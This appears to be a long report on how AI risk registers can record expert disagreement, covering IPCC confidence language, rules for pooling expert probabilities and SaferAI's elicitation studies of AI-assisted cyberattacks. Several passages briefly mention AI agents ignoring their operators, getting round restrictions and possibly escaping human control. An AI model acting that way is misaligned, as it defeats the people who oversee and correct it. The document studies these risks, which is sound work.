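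In the brief, the Panel also acknowledges both camps, writing that some experts find human marginalisation or extinction plausible while others dismiss them as "highly unlikely" (quoted in Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026, *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*). It adds that "no reliable estimate of these outcomes' likelihood is available". That statement is true but, like the House of Lords Library's "uncertain", it doesn't show whether experts are unsure or hold widely different views. Even unreliable figures, such as the 20% and 0.12% from Rosenberg and colleagues' two groups, would give readers an idea of the size of the gap.

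The Panel's definition of loss of control is also broader than the Safety Report's. It covers any situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. If an agent ignored its operators for an hour until an engineer cut the power, that might count as loss of control for the Panel. It wouldn't for the Safety Report, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. An expert could consistently give a 90% chance to the Panel's version and 1% to the Safety Report's, so a compiler who merged the two would make that expert's estimates look contradictory.

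Tucker and colleagues object to the brief for a different reason. They think the incident was an ordinary failure of security and oversight by a company, and that legal liability would justify action without any appeal to a disputed risk of catastrophe. The Panel partly agrees, since its press release describes neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. But liability has limits because, as the Panel points out, some losses could be too large for one firm to cover.

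This dispute would be a problem for a register even if everyone agreed on the chance of another such incident, because how the compiler categorizes the incident may affect what the risk's owner does about it. The owner may fund research into how AI systems acquire their goals if the compiler files it under "loss of control", but pay for audits instead if it is filed under "poor security at AI companies".

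### What can a reader recover from "some experts believe"?

Both panels describe the dispute about extinction in almost the same way, saying that some experts find it plausible and others don't. Readers learn that experts disagree, which an unweighted list would not show, and can follow the references to each side's arguments. Bengio and colleagues cite six sources for the view that extinction is plausible and four for the view that catastrophic outcomes are implausible. These counts are not a reliable measure of how many experts hold each view, because people who consider a risk serious probably write about it more than people who consider it negligible.

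The sentence "Some experts consider this plausible, while others do not" doesn't show how many experts hold each view. Suppose 95 out of 100 experts give a harm a 0.1% chance and the other five give it 30%. The average is about 1.6%. If 95 say 30% and five say 0.1%, the average is about 28.5%. For a harm that would cost $1 billion, the expected loss is about $16 million in the first case and $285 million in the second, so a $100 million safeguard that prevented the harm would be worth buying only in the second. The sentence is accurate in both cases, but readers might wrongly infer from it that the two groups are similar in size.

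The words can also make people who agree appear to disagree. Two experts might both put the chance of extinction at 2%. One might call extinction plausible because 2% is far too high to ignore, while the other calls it highly unlikely because it almost certainly won't happen. They would be on opposite sides of the Panel's sentence even though their estimates are the same.

Authors can avoid most of this and still write in prose. They could write, "Of 100 experts who replied, 95 put the chance by 2050 at about 0.1%, and five put it at about 30%, mainly because they expect monitoring to fail." If nobody has run a survey, they could say they don't know how many experts hold each view.

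## How does the IPCC's confidence language work, and would it suit AI risks?

IPCC authors rate the evidence for each finding and the level of agreement about it, then combine the two ratings into a level of confidence. They sometimes add a term such as "very likely", which stands for a published range of probabilities. Tucker and colleagues want the UN's AI panel to adopt similar language. Parts of the IPCC's system would suit an AI risk register well, especially the rule that authors must explain their ratings, but the confidence level is a poor place to record a dispute.

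The rules come from a short guidance note that a group of IPCC scientists wrote in 2010 for the Fifth Assessment Report. The IPCC kept the same framework for the sixth, as a diagram in its *Impacts, Adaptation and Vulnerability* shows, and has apparently not changed it for the seventh. *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for a workshop in February, still cites the 2010 note as the guide to confidence statements. The IPCC has not endorsed that briefing, and one aim of the workshop was to consider how systematic reviews could improve uncertainty assessments, so the IPCC may still revise the framework. A revision would be late for this cycle, though, because the IPCC (2026) scheduled expert review of the first draft on physical science for August to October.

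### From evidence to a likelihood term

In the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) tell author teams to start by rating the evidence for a finding as "limited", "medium" or "robust", based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is generally most robust when several independent lines of good research agree.

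The team then rates agreement as "low", "medium" or "high". The IPCC gives much less instruction on this step, and people who write about the system define agreement differently. Skea and colleagues treat it as agreement in the literature. Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, define it as the proportion of lines of evidence that support the same conclusion. These definitions probably give similar ratings in a mature science, but they might not in AI, because the people who publish on a risk are often the people who worry about it. Someone compiling a register could find high agreement in the papers and low agreement in a survey of the field.

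Next, the team combines the two ratings into one of five confidence levels: very low, low, medium, high or very high. Confidence should rise with both evidence and agreement, but there is no formula, so two teams with the same ratings can choose different levels. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, the team should report those two ratings without assigning a confidence level.

Mastrandrea and colleagues say that authors should present findings with low or very low confidence only in "areas of major concern", and should carefully explain why they are presenting them. A compiler could use this rule to keep a catastrophic risk on a register despite weak evidence, or to leave it off if they didn't consider it a major concern.

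Only then does the team consider a likelihood term:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors can also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). The ranges overlap, so an event with a 4% chance is unlikely, very unlikely and extremely unlikely. "About as likely as not" is a claim about probability, so authors shouldn't use it to mean that they have no idea.

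The probability can come from statistics, models or a structured survey of experts, so a lack of past cases doesn't by itself rule it out. But authors should normally give one only when their confidence is high or very high. The IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* explains this as a response to outside reviewers, who wanted authors to give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with sufficient evidence. The reviewers also objected to authors using the confidence scale to give probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. Before the 2010 note, each confidence level had a number, with "high confidence" meaning about an 8 in 10 chance. The note removed those numbers, and readers should no longer treat confidence as a probability.

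Finally, the team writes a "traceable account", a passage in the chapter that describes the evidence, the agreement and the reasoning behind the rating. A reader who doubts a sentence in the summary can then check its basis.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on a view once someone expresses it, and then become overconfident in it. They suggest that each author write down an individual assessment before the discussion starts, and that teams decide early where they will describe a range of views and where they need a collective one. This is sound advice, but the note doesn't require teams to publish the individual assessments. For a risk register, those would be the most valuable part of the record, because they show how far apart the authors were before the discussion.

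### One word for two different problems

A team could reasonably give "medium confidence" to two findings for very different reasons. One might have limited evidence and high agreement, because experts accept it on the basis of two small studies and nobody has looked further. The other might have robust evidence and low agreement, because experts are split over what fifty large studies mean.

The owner of a risk would want to know which kind of finding it was. More studies would help with the first, perhaps a great deal, but might do nothing for the second, where the experts already have plenty of data and disagree about how to interpret it.

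Some IPCC authors dislike merging evidence and agreement too. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed experts who were working on the sixth assessment cycle. One commented that evidence and agreement cannot "be squashed into a single confidence statement" and reported using only the two separate ratings. Most of the others were willing to combine them. Between 210 and 247 experts considered each of seven combinations, and only 14% declined to give a confidence level when the evidence was robust but agreement was low. On average the experts gave slightly more weight to evidence than to agreement, so the confidence level may reveal even less about disagreement than the official diagram suggests.

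A register can avoid this problem by printing both ratings and leaving out the confidence level, which the IPCC's rules already allow in some cases. But readers still can't learn from "low agreement" what the rival positions are, how many people hold them or how far apart they are. Those details have to go in the traceable account.

### How should confidence and likelihood fit together?

The two scales can be puzzling when used together. A well-known example concerns climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The Fifth Assessment expressed high confidence that the answer was "likely" between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, but only medium confidence that it was "very unlikely" to be above 6°C.

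The first statement puts at least 66% of the probability between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, so the chance of more than 6°C is at most about a third. Presumably the authors should have high confidence in that as well, which makes it unclear whether their confidence about warming above 6°C was high or medium.

Helgeson, Bradley and Hill, whose work Kause and colleagues discuss, attach confidence to a statement about an outcome's probability rather than to the outcome itself. A team can have high confidence that the probability is below 33% and only medium confidence that it is below 10%, because the second statement gives a narrower range. With the same evidence, the team can always gain confidence by widening the range, or narrow the range by accepting less confidence.

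Mathematically, the authors' medium-confidence view is a set of probability distributions, each of which assigns a probability to every possible answer. Their high-confidence view is a larger set that contains the first. At either level, the range for an outcome runs from the lowest to the highest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, so the high-confidence range is at least as wide as the medium-confidence range. Several findings about the same quantity are consistent if a single nested series of sets could have produced all of them.

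A risk register could give a wider range with high confidence and a narrower one with medium confidence, such as "below 33% (high confidence), below 10% (medium confidence)". The risk's owner could then plan for the wider range when a mistake would be irreversible and for the narrower one when it would be easy to fix.

It works less well when the experts form two camps, like Rosenberg and colleagues' concerned and sceptical groups. If the inner set contains only one camp's view, it ignores the other. If it contains both, the printed range runs from 0.12% to 20%, which makes 5% look like a moderate position with expert support, when it may be one that neither camp accepts.

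In practice, IPCC authors have not settled on a single interpretation. Mach and colleagues analyzed the fourth and fifth assessments and found that author teams related confidence to likelihood in different ways and often didn't make clear how. For *Confident, likely, or both*, Janzwood (2020) interviewed authors from three later special reports and found the same confusion. If they wrote that Arctic sea ice has "very likely" shrunk, some authors would mean that they are at least 90% sure it has. Others would mean that a particular analysis produced a figure of at least 90%, and would still want to judge whether the analysis was any good.

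Janzwood attributes some of the inconsistency to time pressure and weak oversight. He also found that use of the terms in the summaries for policymakers grew from 4.3 per page in the fourth assessment to about 11 in the two special reports of 2019. A small team with one editor could probably apply the rules more consistently than hundreds of IPCC authors, but it would first have to choose an interpretation and print it at the front of the register.

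### What do readers think the words mean?

A defined vocabulary only works if readers know the definitions. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested this on 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, about 60% of them students. Each volunteer read 13 sentences adapted or copied from an IPCC report and gave a best estimate of the probability the IPCC authors intended, along with the lowest and highest plausible values.

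There were four groups. One saw only the sentences. Another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time by clicking a button. The other two saw a range of numbers beside each term in the sentence. One of these groups saw the IPCC's own wide ranges, and the other saw narrower ones.

Readers interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intends. For one sentence containing "very likely", which should mean at least 90%, a quarter of them gave a figure below 70%. They were further off with "very unlikely", which should mean at most 10%. The median estimate among people who saw no numbers in the text was 33%. One of the three sentences they read contained a double negative, which probably made it harder to interpret, although the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences with the same term.

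The table of definitions made surprisingly little difference. Even when readers could open it with one click, 52% gave a range for "very unlikely" that lay entirely outside the IPCC's range. Putting numbers in the sentence itself worked better. Across the four main terms, the share of best estimates outside the official range fell from 53% to 41%. The median estimate for "very unlikely" fell from 33% to 17%, which is much closer to the official range but still too high.

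Budescu (2016), *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, describes the same pattern beyond Illinois, in a larger study with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences, and in every sample they understood the terms as closer to 50% than the authors intended. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reports that the vast majority put "very likely" at around 70%, and that adding numbers to the terms doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme ones. Numbers also made interpretations more similar across languages. That would matter for an international register, since *Lost in translation* found that Chinese readers strayed from the IPCC's definitions much more than British readers did, and varied more among themselves.

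Budescu's other remedy is to redraw the boundaries to match ordinary usage. He and his colleagues derived new boundaries from American answers and tested them on the Australian and British samples. About 40% of estimates fell in the right range, compared with 26% under the IPCC's definitions. The new boundaries may suit rainfall, but they would suit catastrophic risks poorly, because ordinary readers use "very unlikely" for a wider range than the IPCC does, and a compiler of catastrophic risks needs finer distinctions at the low end of the scale.

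The IPCC's likelihood scale is too coarse for catastrophic risks. Its lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers every probability below 1%. For a disaster that would cost $100 billion, a 0.9% chance is an expected loss of $900 million and a 0.001% chance is an expected loss of $1 million, yet both would get the same term. A register of catastrophic risks therefore needs to print the numbers, and the words add little to them.

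Budescu, Broomell and Por also suggest that authors vary the width of the printed range to show how much consensus there is, for instance "likely (66%–85%)" in one sentence and "likely (80%–90%)" in another. For "very likely", readers who saw narrow ranges gave answers that typically spanned 11 percentage points, compared with 23 for those who saw wide ones. Width works well for showing uncertainty but poorly for showing a split, because a range of 0–20% could describe either ten experts who are each unsure where in that range the answer lies or the two camps in panel B.

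### The authors don't follow the table either

Kause and colleagues gave the IPCC experts a similar test. The experts saw "likely" and "very unlikely", each with either high or medium confidence, and gave the range of probabilities that they thought each combination represented. The researchers counted an answer as accurate if the whole range fell within the IPCC's own:

| Combination | Ranges that matched the guidance |
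|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

These experts write the reports, so the results are rather discouraging. Part of the drop at medium confidence comes from experts giving wider ranges, which are more likely to cross the official boundary. Kause and colleagues think this conflicts with Helgeson, Bradley and Hill, who associate wider ranges with more confidence, but the two seem reconcilable. An expert who reads "likely, medium confidence" may be working out what range they could state with high confidence, and on Helgeson, Bradley and Hill's account that range should be wider.

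The survey also found that 81% of physical scientists said they followed the guidance on confidence always or very frequently, compared with 53% of social scientists. The comparison included only 16 physical scientists, so the exact gap is unreliable, but the comments help to explain it. One expert asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?" AI risk involves many questions of this sort, including the dispute over AI companions, and a likelihood term would hide how much the answers depend on theory or values.

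### Does the system understate extreme outcomes?

Herrando-Pérez and colleagues counted 3,191 confidence and likelihood terms in the Fifth Assessment's volume on physical science. In the volume's summary for policymakers, 59% of the confidence terms were medium or lower, and 58% of the likelihood terms were only "likely" or "unlikely". The researchers call the tone "remarkably conservative", given how strongly scientists agree that people are changing the climate.

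The count doesn't show that IPCC authors understated anything. Mastrandrea and colleagues allow authors to state overwhelming findings as plain facts, without an uncertainty qualifier, so the most certain findings can drop out of the count. The rest of a long report is about details, such as rainfall in one region, where medium confidence may be the right rating. Showing understatement would require comparing the ratings with what later happened.

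*Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on the IPCC, describes how IPCC scientists left rapid changes in ice flow out of the Fourth Assessment because they could not agree on how to assess them. They noted the omission, but the sea-level projections covered only the processes they could assess. The chapter also argues that the demand for rated findings keeps knowledge that scientists can't easily rate out of the "key findings" that policymakers read.

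The 2010 note was partly an attempt to do better. Mastrandrea and colleagues point out that improbable outcomes can matter most when the damage is large or irreversible, and encourage authors to describe the tails of the distribution, with numbers if possible and in words if not. This advice conflicts somewhat with the rule that authors normally need high confidence to state a likelihood, because evidence about extremes is usually the weakest.

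The Sixth Assessment addressed this more directly with a separate category, "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes", for events whose probability is low or poorly known but whose effects could be severe. Its 2021 volume on physical science gave a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 under very high emissions. It also said that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out, and labelled that figure "low confidence". Planners can therefore see both the range that most of the evidence supports and the higher rise that might flood their town.

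This is probably the most useful thing for an AI register to copy. It lets a compiler describe a catastrophe in concrete terms without claiming to know its probability. Compilers would need to be selective, since people can say that almost anything "cannot be ruled out", and a register that included every such outcome would soon be as long as MIT's.

Politics can also affect which extremes stay in the text. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. *Uncertainty* reports that at the 2021 session, Saudi Arabia's delegates objected to "unequivocally" and to "dominant", which they said was not IPCC-calibrated language. Germany argued instead that statements of fact didn't need a rating. An AI company or government with a say over a risk register's text could use similar objections to weaken a warning.

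### Rating two claims about AI

Here is what happens when the 2010 procedure meets two AI risks. The ratings are illustrative, and another compiler might change some of them.

The first claim is that AI will make fraud losses over the next two years higher than they would otherwise be. There is direct evidence that criminals can use AI to steal large sums. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues. But we can't work out from a case like that how much AI adds to total losses. Victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI, some of the fraud would have happened anyway, and banks use AI to catch criminals. "Medium evidence" therefore seems fair. Agreement that AI increases losses is probably high, though estimates of the amount would vary.

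A compiler could defend either medium or high confidence here. In the IPCC's terms, the compiler knows the direction of the change but not its size, so should give a confidence level and no likelihood. Even for a risk this familiar, giving a probability would require a more specific claim, such as reported losses in one country exceeding a stated sum by a stated date, and a long record of past figures.

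The second claim is that people will lose control of AI systems, in Bengio and colleagues' narrow sense, by 2100. The evidence includes theoretical arguments, laboratory tests and incidents such as the one at OpenAI this summer, but nobody has observed the outcome. Experts disagree about how much can be inferred from this evidence about more capable systems. The claim therefore rates as "limited evidence, low agreement", so the compiler shouldn't assign it a confidence level or a likelihood.

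| | AI-enabled fraud | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Medium | Limited |
| Agreement | High on direction | Low |
| Confidence | Medium or high | Not assigned |
| Likelihood | Not assigned | Not assigned |

The second column is accurate but doesn't help much with a decision. Most other catastrophic AI risks might well get the same four words, in which case the owner couldn't use them to choose between risks.

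A compiler who ignored the rules and added a likelihood term could make things worse by hiding the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues' figures illustrate the problem, although they are for existential catastrophe, which is a narrower event than loss of control. Both groups' estimates fall within "unlikely", because that range starts at zero, so both groups could accept a sentence that called the catastrophe unlikely.

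The IPCC's guidance offers a way to get more out of the second claim. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that when one finding depends on another, authors should consider rating the two separately. A compiler could do this for Bengio and colleagues' three conditions for loss of control:

- *Capability:* limited evidence, low agreement, because the claim is about systems that don't exist yet.
- *Harmful tendency:* medium evidence, medium agreement. Tests and incidents show AI agents getting round restrictions, but experts differ over whether this would persist in better-trained systems.
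- *Opportunity:* limited evidence, low agreement, because it depends on how well companies and governments restrict and monitor future systems.

The owner can now see that tests can improve the evidence on tendency fairly soon, while the dispute about opportunity is partly about whether institutions will do their jobs. The compiler should still include each camp's numbers, with reasons, in the traceable account.

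### Is it worth the trouble?

The most obvious objection to using the IPCC's confidence language for AI risks is that the literature is thin. The IPCC assesses thousands of papers, but *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* argues that its confidence statements still often rest on expert judgement instead of a transparent process that others could repeat. The paper recommends systematic reviews as a firmer basis. These might be feasible for AI-enabled fraud, but a systematic review of loss of control would mostly collect arguments, and a compiler who rated them would be giving an opinion in official-looking language.

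Readers may also mistake a weak rating for a small risk. "Low confidence" in a catastrophe means that the basis for the finding is weak, but a busy minister could easily read it as "probably won't happen". Kause and colleagues cite research suggesting that the confidence level beside a likelihood term can change how probable people think an event is. One of the IPCC experts in their survey complained that uncertainty statements "are often used to fully dismiss the findings". This is a good reason to avoid "low confidence" and keep "limited evidence", which is harder to mistake for a probability.

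Speed is also a problem, though a smaller one. According to Skea and colleagues, an IPCC report can take three or four years to produce. By then, AI systems would have changed so much that many of the ratings would be useless. A register can be updated faster because its compilers can revise one entry without reopening the rest. They should date each rating and say what kind of event would prompt a review. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that people stick too closely to earlier estimates, so it would be sensible for somebody to rate the evidence occasionally without seeing the old entry.

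Without base rates, a compiler following the IPCC's rules can't give most catastrophic risks a likelihood term, but can still rate the evidence and agreement. Where experts have given probabilities, the register can report them as the experts' estimates without endorsing any of them.

Even so, the traceable account would be a large improvement on most existing registers, where a reader sees a rating but cannot tell who chose it or why. It also depends less on a mature science than the other parts of the IPCC's approach do. A page per entry with the evidence, the rival positions and the individual estimates from before the discussion would be useful even if the compiler never used the word "confidence".

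## What happens to disagreement when expert estimates are combined into one number?

The rule a compiler uses to pool experts' probabilities can greatly change the result. If three experts put the chance of the same AI disaster, over the same period, at 0.1%, 1% and 20%, common rules give combined estimates ranging from 1% to 7%. For a disaster that would cost $100 billion, the expected loss from the same three estimates is therefore $1 billion under one rule and $7 billion under another.

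### What each rule does to a lone high estimate

The simplest rule is the mean, also known as the linear pool:

pooled probability = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The mean of the three experts' estimates is 7.0%, and about 95% of that comes from the one who said 20%. A single high estimate can dominate the mean, while a single low one hardly affects it.

The median is the middle estimate, here 1%. It doesn't depend on how far away the other estimates are, so it would be 1% whether the most worried expert said 2% or 90%.

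The geometric mean of odds falls between these two. The odds of an event are p / (1 − p), so a 20% chance has odds of 0.25, or one to four. The rule multiplies the experts' odds together and takes the nth root:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

Dividing the pooled odds by one plus the pooled odds converts them back to a probability, here 1.3%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes this pooling rule as taking the ordinary average of the experts' log-odds. On the log-odds scale, the step from 1% down to 0.1% is about as large as the step from 1% up to 9%, so very low estimates can shift the result as much as high ones.

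The table shows what happens if the most worried expert becomes more worried, or the least worried expert becomes even less so:

| Rule | 0.1%, 1%, 20% | 0.1%, 1%, 50% | 0.001%, 1%, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.0% | 17.0% | 7.0% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.3% | 2.1% | 0.3% |

The geometric rule also gives any expert a veto. If one says exactly 0%, the pooled probability is 0% unless another says 100%. In that case the formula becomes 0/0 and has no answer, as *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out. A compiler who uses this rule has to ask experts what they mean by 0%.

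The median is unstable for panel B, where five experts say 0% and five say 20%. By convention, the median is 10%, halfway between the two middle estimates. If one expert changed to the other estimate, it would become 0% or 20%.

The choice of rule doesn't matter much for everyday forecasts. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) opens with a meteorologist whose models put the chance of a hurricane at 10%, 25% and 70%. The median is 25%, the geometric mean of odds gives 31% and the mean is 35%, so the highest result is only 1.4 times the lowest. For the three AI experts, the highest result is seven times the lowest. The choice matters most when probabilities are small and experts differ by orders of magnitude, as they do about AI catastrophes.

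### Do the experts know the same things?

Suppose two doctors both think a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and each moves to 80% after seeing a positive test result. If they saw the same result, their combined estimate should be 80%. If they saw results from two independent tests, they have twice as much evidence. Each result multiplies the odds by 4, so the combined odds should be 16 to 1, or about 94%.

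When every expert says 80%, the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds all give 80%, whether or not the experts share their information. That is reasonable if they do, but not extreme enough if each expert knows something different. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) cites two earlier papers that show the mean has this problem on average.

The usual remedy is "extremising", which pushes the pooled probability away from 50%. *Every pooling rule has its world* describes a version in which the analyst multiplies the average log-odds by a number greater than one, and it cites studies that found this improved scores in forecasting tournaments. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) gives a partial explanation. When experts hold different information, a small push is more likely to help than to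 hurt.

Extremising an AI catastrophe estimate would be risky. With a multiplier of 1.5, the three experts' combined estimate falls from 1.3% to 0.16%, because extremising pushes small probabilities away from 50% and towards zero. That makes sense only if the experts started near 50% and each found separate reasons for doubt. If they all started at 1% and then found independent evidence, the correct combination is about 2.4%, higher than the plain geometric figure. But AI risk experts have probably read many of the same papers, and nobody has recorded their starting estimates.

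### Weights that experts have to earn

All the rules so far treat experts equally. Roger Cooke's "classical model" tests experts on questions from their own field, to which the organisers know or will soon learn the answers, and gives more weight to those who do well. The World Health Organization used it to estimate how much disease comes from different foods.

*Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* explains the two scores that the model uses. For each quantity, the expert gives three points, such as the values that the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Over 20 test questions, the truth should fall below a well-calibrated expert's lowest point about once, above the highest about once, and in each of the two middle gaps about nine times. "Statistical accuracy" measures how well the expert's results fit that pattern. "Informativeness" rewards narrow ranges,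 since anyone could catch the truth by making every range enormous. The weights are then:

weight = (accuracy × informativeness) / (sum of the same product over all experts)

An expert whose accuracy falls below a cut-off gets no weight. According to *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, which reports the WHO results, the weights depend mostly on accuracy, so an expert can't make up for poor accuracy by being precise.

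Under this model, the weight given to a lone high estimate depends on the expert's record. If the expert who said 20% fails the test and the other two do equally well, the pooled figure is 0.55%. If that expert earns 80% of the weight and the others 10% each, it is 16%. This is an appealing way to treat an outlier because it favors experts who tend to be right, whether or not they agree with their colleagues. But it doesn't adjust for shared information, so two experts who learned everything from the same textbook would each get full weight.

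### Which rule predicts best?

The evidence for earned weights is fairly good in estimating quantities, the field where Cooke's model began. *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, which defends a study that used the model to estimate sea-level rise from melting ice sheets, describes a test by Eggstaff and colleagues on 62 expert studies. They split each study's test questions into two parts in every possible way, set the weights using one part and scored the combined judgement on the other. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) summarises research of this kind as showing that earned weights give more accurate, better calibrated and more informative combined judgements than equal weights do.

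However, Hanea and colleagues point out that all those results concern quantities, such as next year's oil price, not the probabilities of events. Scores for event probabilities are less stable, so organisers would need many more test questions to tell a good expert from a lucky one. Many studies of events therefore leave out test questions.

Hanea and colleagues looked for substitutes, weighting experts by signs of good judgement such as the reasons they gave, how willing they were to change their minds and how narrow their ranges were. They tested the resulting rules on three datasets, one about whether social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the study and two from a US intelligence research programme. Most of the new rules beat both the simple mean and the median, but most also performed very similarly to each other, so a compiler probably doesn't need to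 spend long choosing between them.

It is hard to tell whether these results carry over to catastrophes, partly because forecasting scores barely separate small probabilities until the event happens. The Brier score, a standard measure on which lower is better, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If there is no disaster, a forecast of 7% scores 0.005 and a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001. The 1% forecast would score slightly better in most years even if the true probability were 7%. To tell the two apart, a researcher would want something like a hundred comparable cases, to see whether about one or about seven ended in disaster.

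The test questions may also measure the wrong skill. An organiser could ask AI experts to predict next year's benchmark results or the number of reported cyberattacks, and accurate predictions would be a reason to trust them on similar questions. But whether people could contain an AI system much more capable than themselves depends on claims that those questions don't test. An expert or a sceptic with an excellent record could still be badly wrong about containment.

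### The IDEA protocol and a pilot that split in two

The way organisers collect estimates can reduce disagreement before anyone applies a formula. Much of the recent work on AI risk uses a procedure called IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate:

- *Investigate:* Each expert studies the question alone and writes down the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the range contains the truth.
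- *Discuss:* The experts see each other's estimates and reasons, then talk through the differences, usually with a facilitator.
- *Estimate:* Each expert privately gives a second set of answers.
- *Aggregate:* The organisers pool the second answers with a formula.

IDEA is a modified Delphi study, but the experts don't have to reach consensus. They hold a discussion to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and consider why they might be wrong. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates it in natural resource management. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) introduces it to researchers who run trials for rare diseases.

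The lowest and highest values are easier to interpret for some questions than others. An expert who says that between 5% and 30% of ransomware attacks succeed is describing a frequency that somebody could in principle count. A one-off event like human extinction has no such frequency, and Hanea and colleagues report that many researchers justify asking for a range mainly on the grounds that it makes people think harder about their best guess.

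SaferAI, a non-profit in Paris, tried IDEA on AI risk in a small pilot. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create malware with an AI system's help. They gave the experts a starting figure of 25% for the chance of success without AI. The experts then looked at five hacking puzzles of increasing difficulty and, for each one, imagined an AI system that could solve it but nothing harder.

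The organisers split the experts into two groups, each with people from the public and private sectors, and gave both the same material. The groups still reached different conclusions. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skill, so an AI system that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B reasoned that real malware development is messy and involves many connected problems, so skill at isolated puzzles would help only a little. For an AI system that could solve the hardest tasks, the combined estimate was 40–65%, and much of that range came from the disagreement between the groups.

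Only seven experts answered every question, and Murray and colleagues excluded two people who had misunderstood what was being asked. AI systems have also improved enormously since, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest, but the individual answers still show how estimates changed between rounds. On the easiest puzzle, four members of Group A began between 27% and 35% and ended between 28% and 29%. In Group B, one expert began at 75% and dropped to 30% after a five-minute discussion, when the other two published estimates were 25% and 25.5%. That expert may have realised that 75% was a mistake, or may just have given in. Either way, a register that kept only the second-round estimates would lose the 75%.

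### Morgan's objection, and the need for a number

In the talk *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Granger Morgan, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, warns against treating expert judgement as a cheap alternative to doing the science. Morgan also argues that pooling estimates can mislead when experts hold different models of how the world works. For example, a figure halfway between the estimates of Groups A and B describes neither a world in which puzzle-solving AI transforms crime nor one in which it hardly matters.

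Someone who saw only a wide range of estimates might also fund the wrong research, such as more puzzles. Murray and colleagues conclude that more puzzles won't help, because the groups disagree about what solving one proves. They recommend "uplift studies", which measure how much better people do at a realistic task with AI than without it. They based that recommendation on the two rationales, which an average would have hidden.

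One argument for combining estimates is that decision-makers need a number. For example, the $5 million safeguard that would prevent a $100 million harm is worth buying if the chance of the harm is above 5%. By buying it or not, the risk owner treats the probability as above or below 5%, even if nobody writes a probability down. Morgan also accepts that elicitation can be useful when people have to decide.

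This reply is correct but incomplete, and it supports using the mean. Suppose each expert has a different model and the owner thinks all three are equally likely to be right. The overall chance of harm is then the mean of 0.1%, 1% and 20%, or about 7%. That figure can still be a reasonable basis for deciding whether to buy the safeguard, even though no expert believes it. An owner who used the median or the geometric mean of odds would reject the purchase, although the one-in-three chance that the worried expert is right would justify it.

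The weak point is the assumption that the experts are "equally likely to be right". If the compiler had invited two more experts who said 0.1%, the mean would have been 4.3% and the owner would have kept the money, even though nobody had learned anything new about AI. With a larger panel, like Saeri and colleagues' 272 experts, each invitation matters less, but the mix of professions still matters. The decision may need a single number, but the register should also show who contributed to it and what each of them said. The owner can ignore the disagreement if every expert's model leads to the same answer to "should we buy this?", but needs to know about it if the answers differ.

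### Splitting a harm into steps

After the pilot, SaferAI extended its approach to whole scenarios. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. They calculate the expected damage per year as:

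attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success costs $500,000, the expected damage is $20 million. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, such as getting into a network, running malicious code and moving to other computers. The team sets the figures for attacks without AI, using past data where it can. Experts then estimate how the figures would change if attackers had AI systems of increasing ability, judging each step assuming the earlier ones succeeded.

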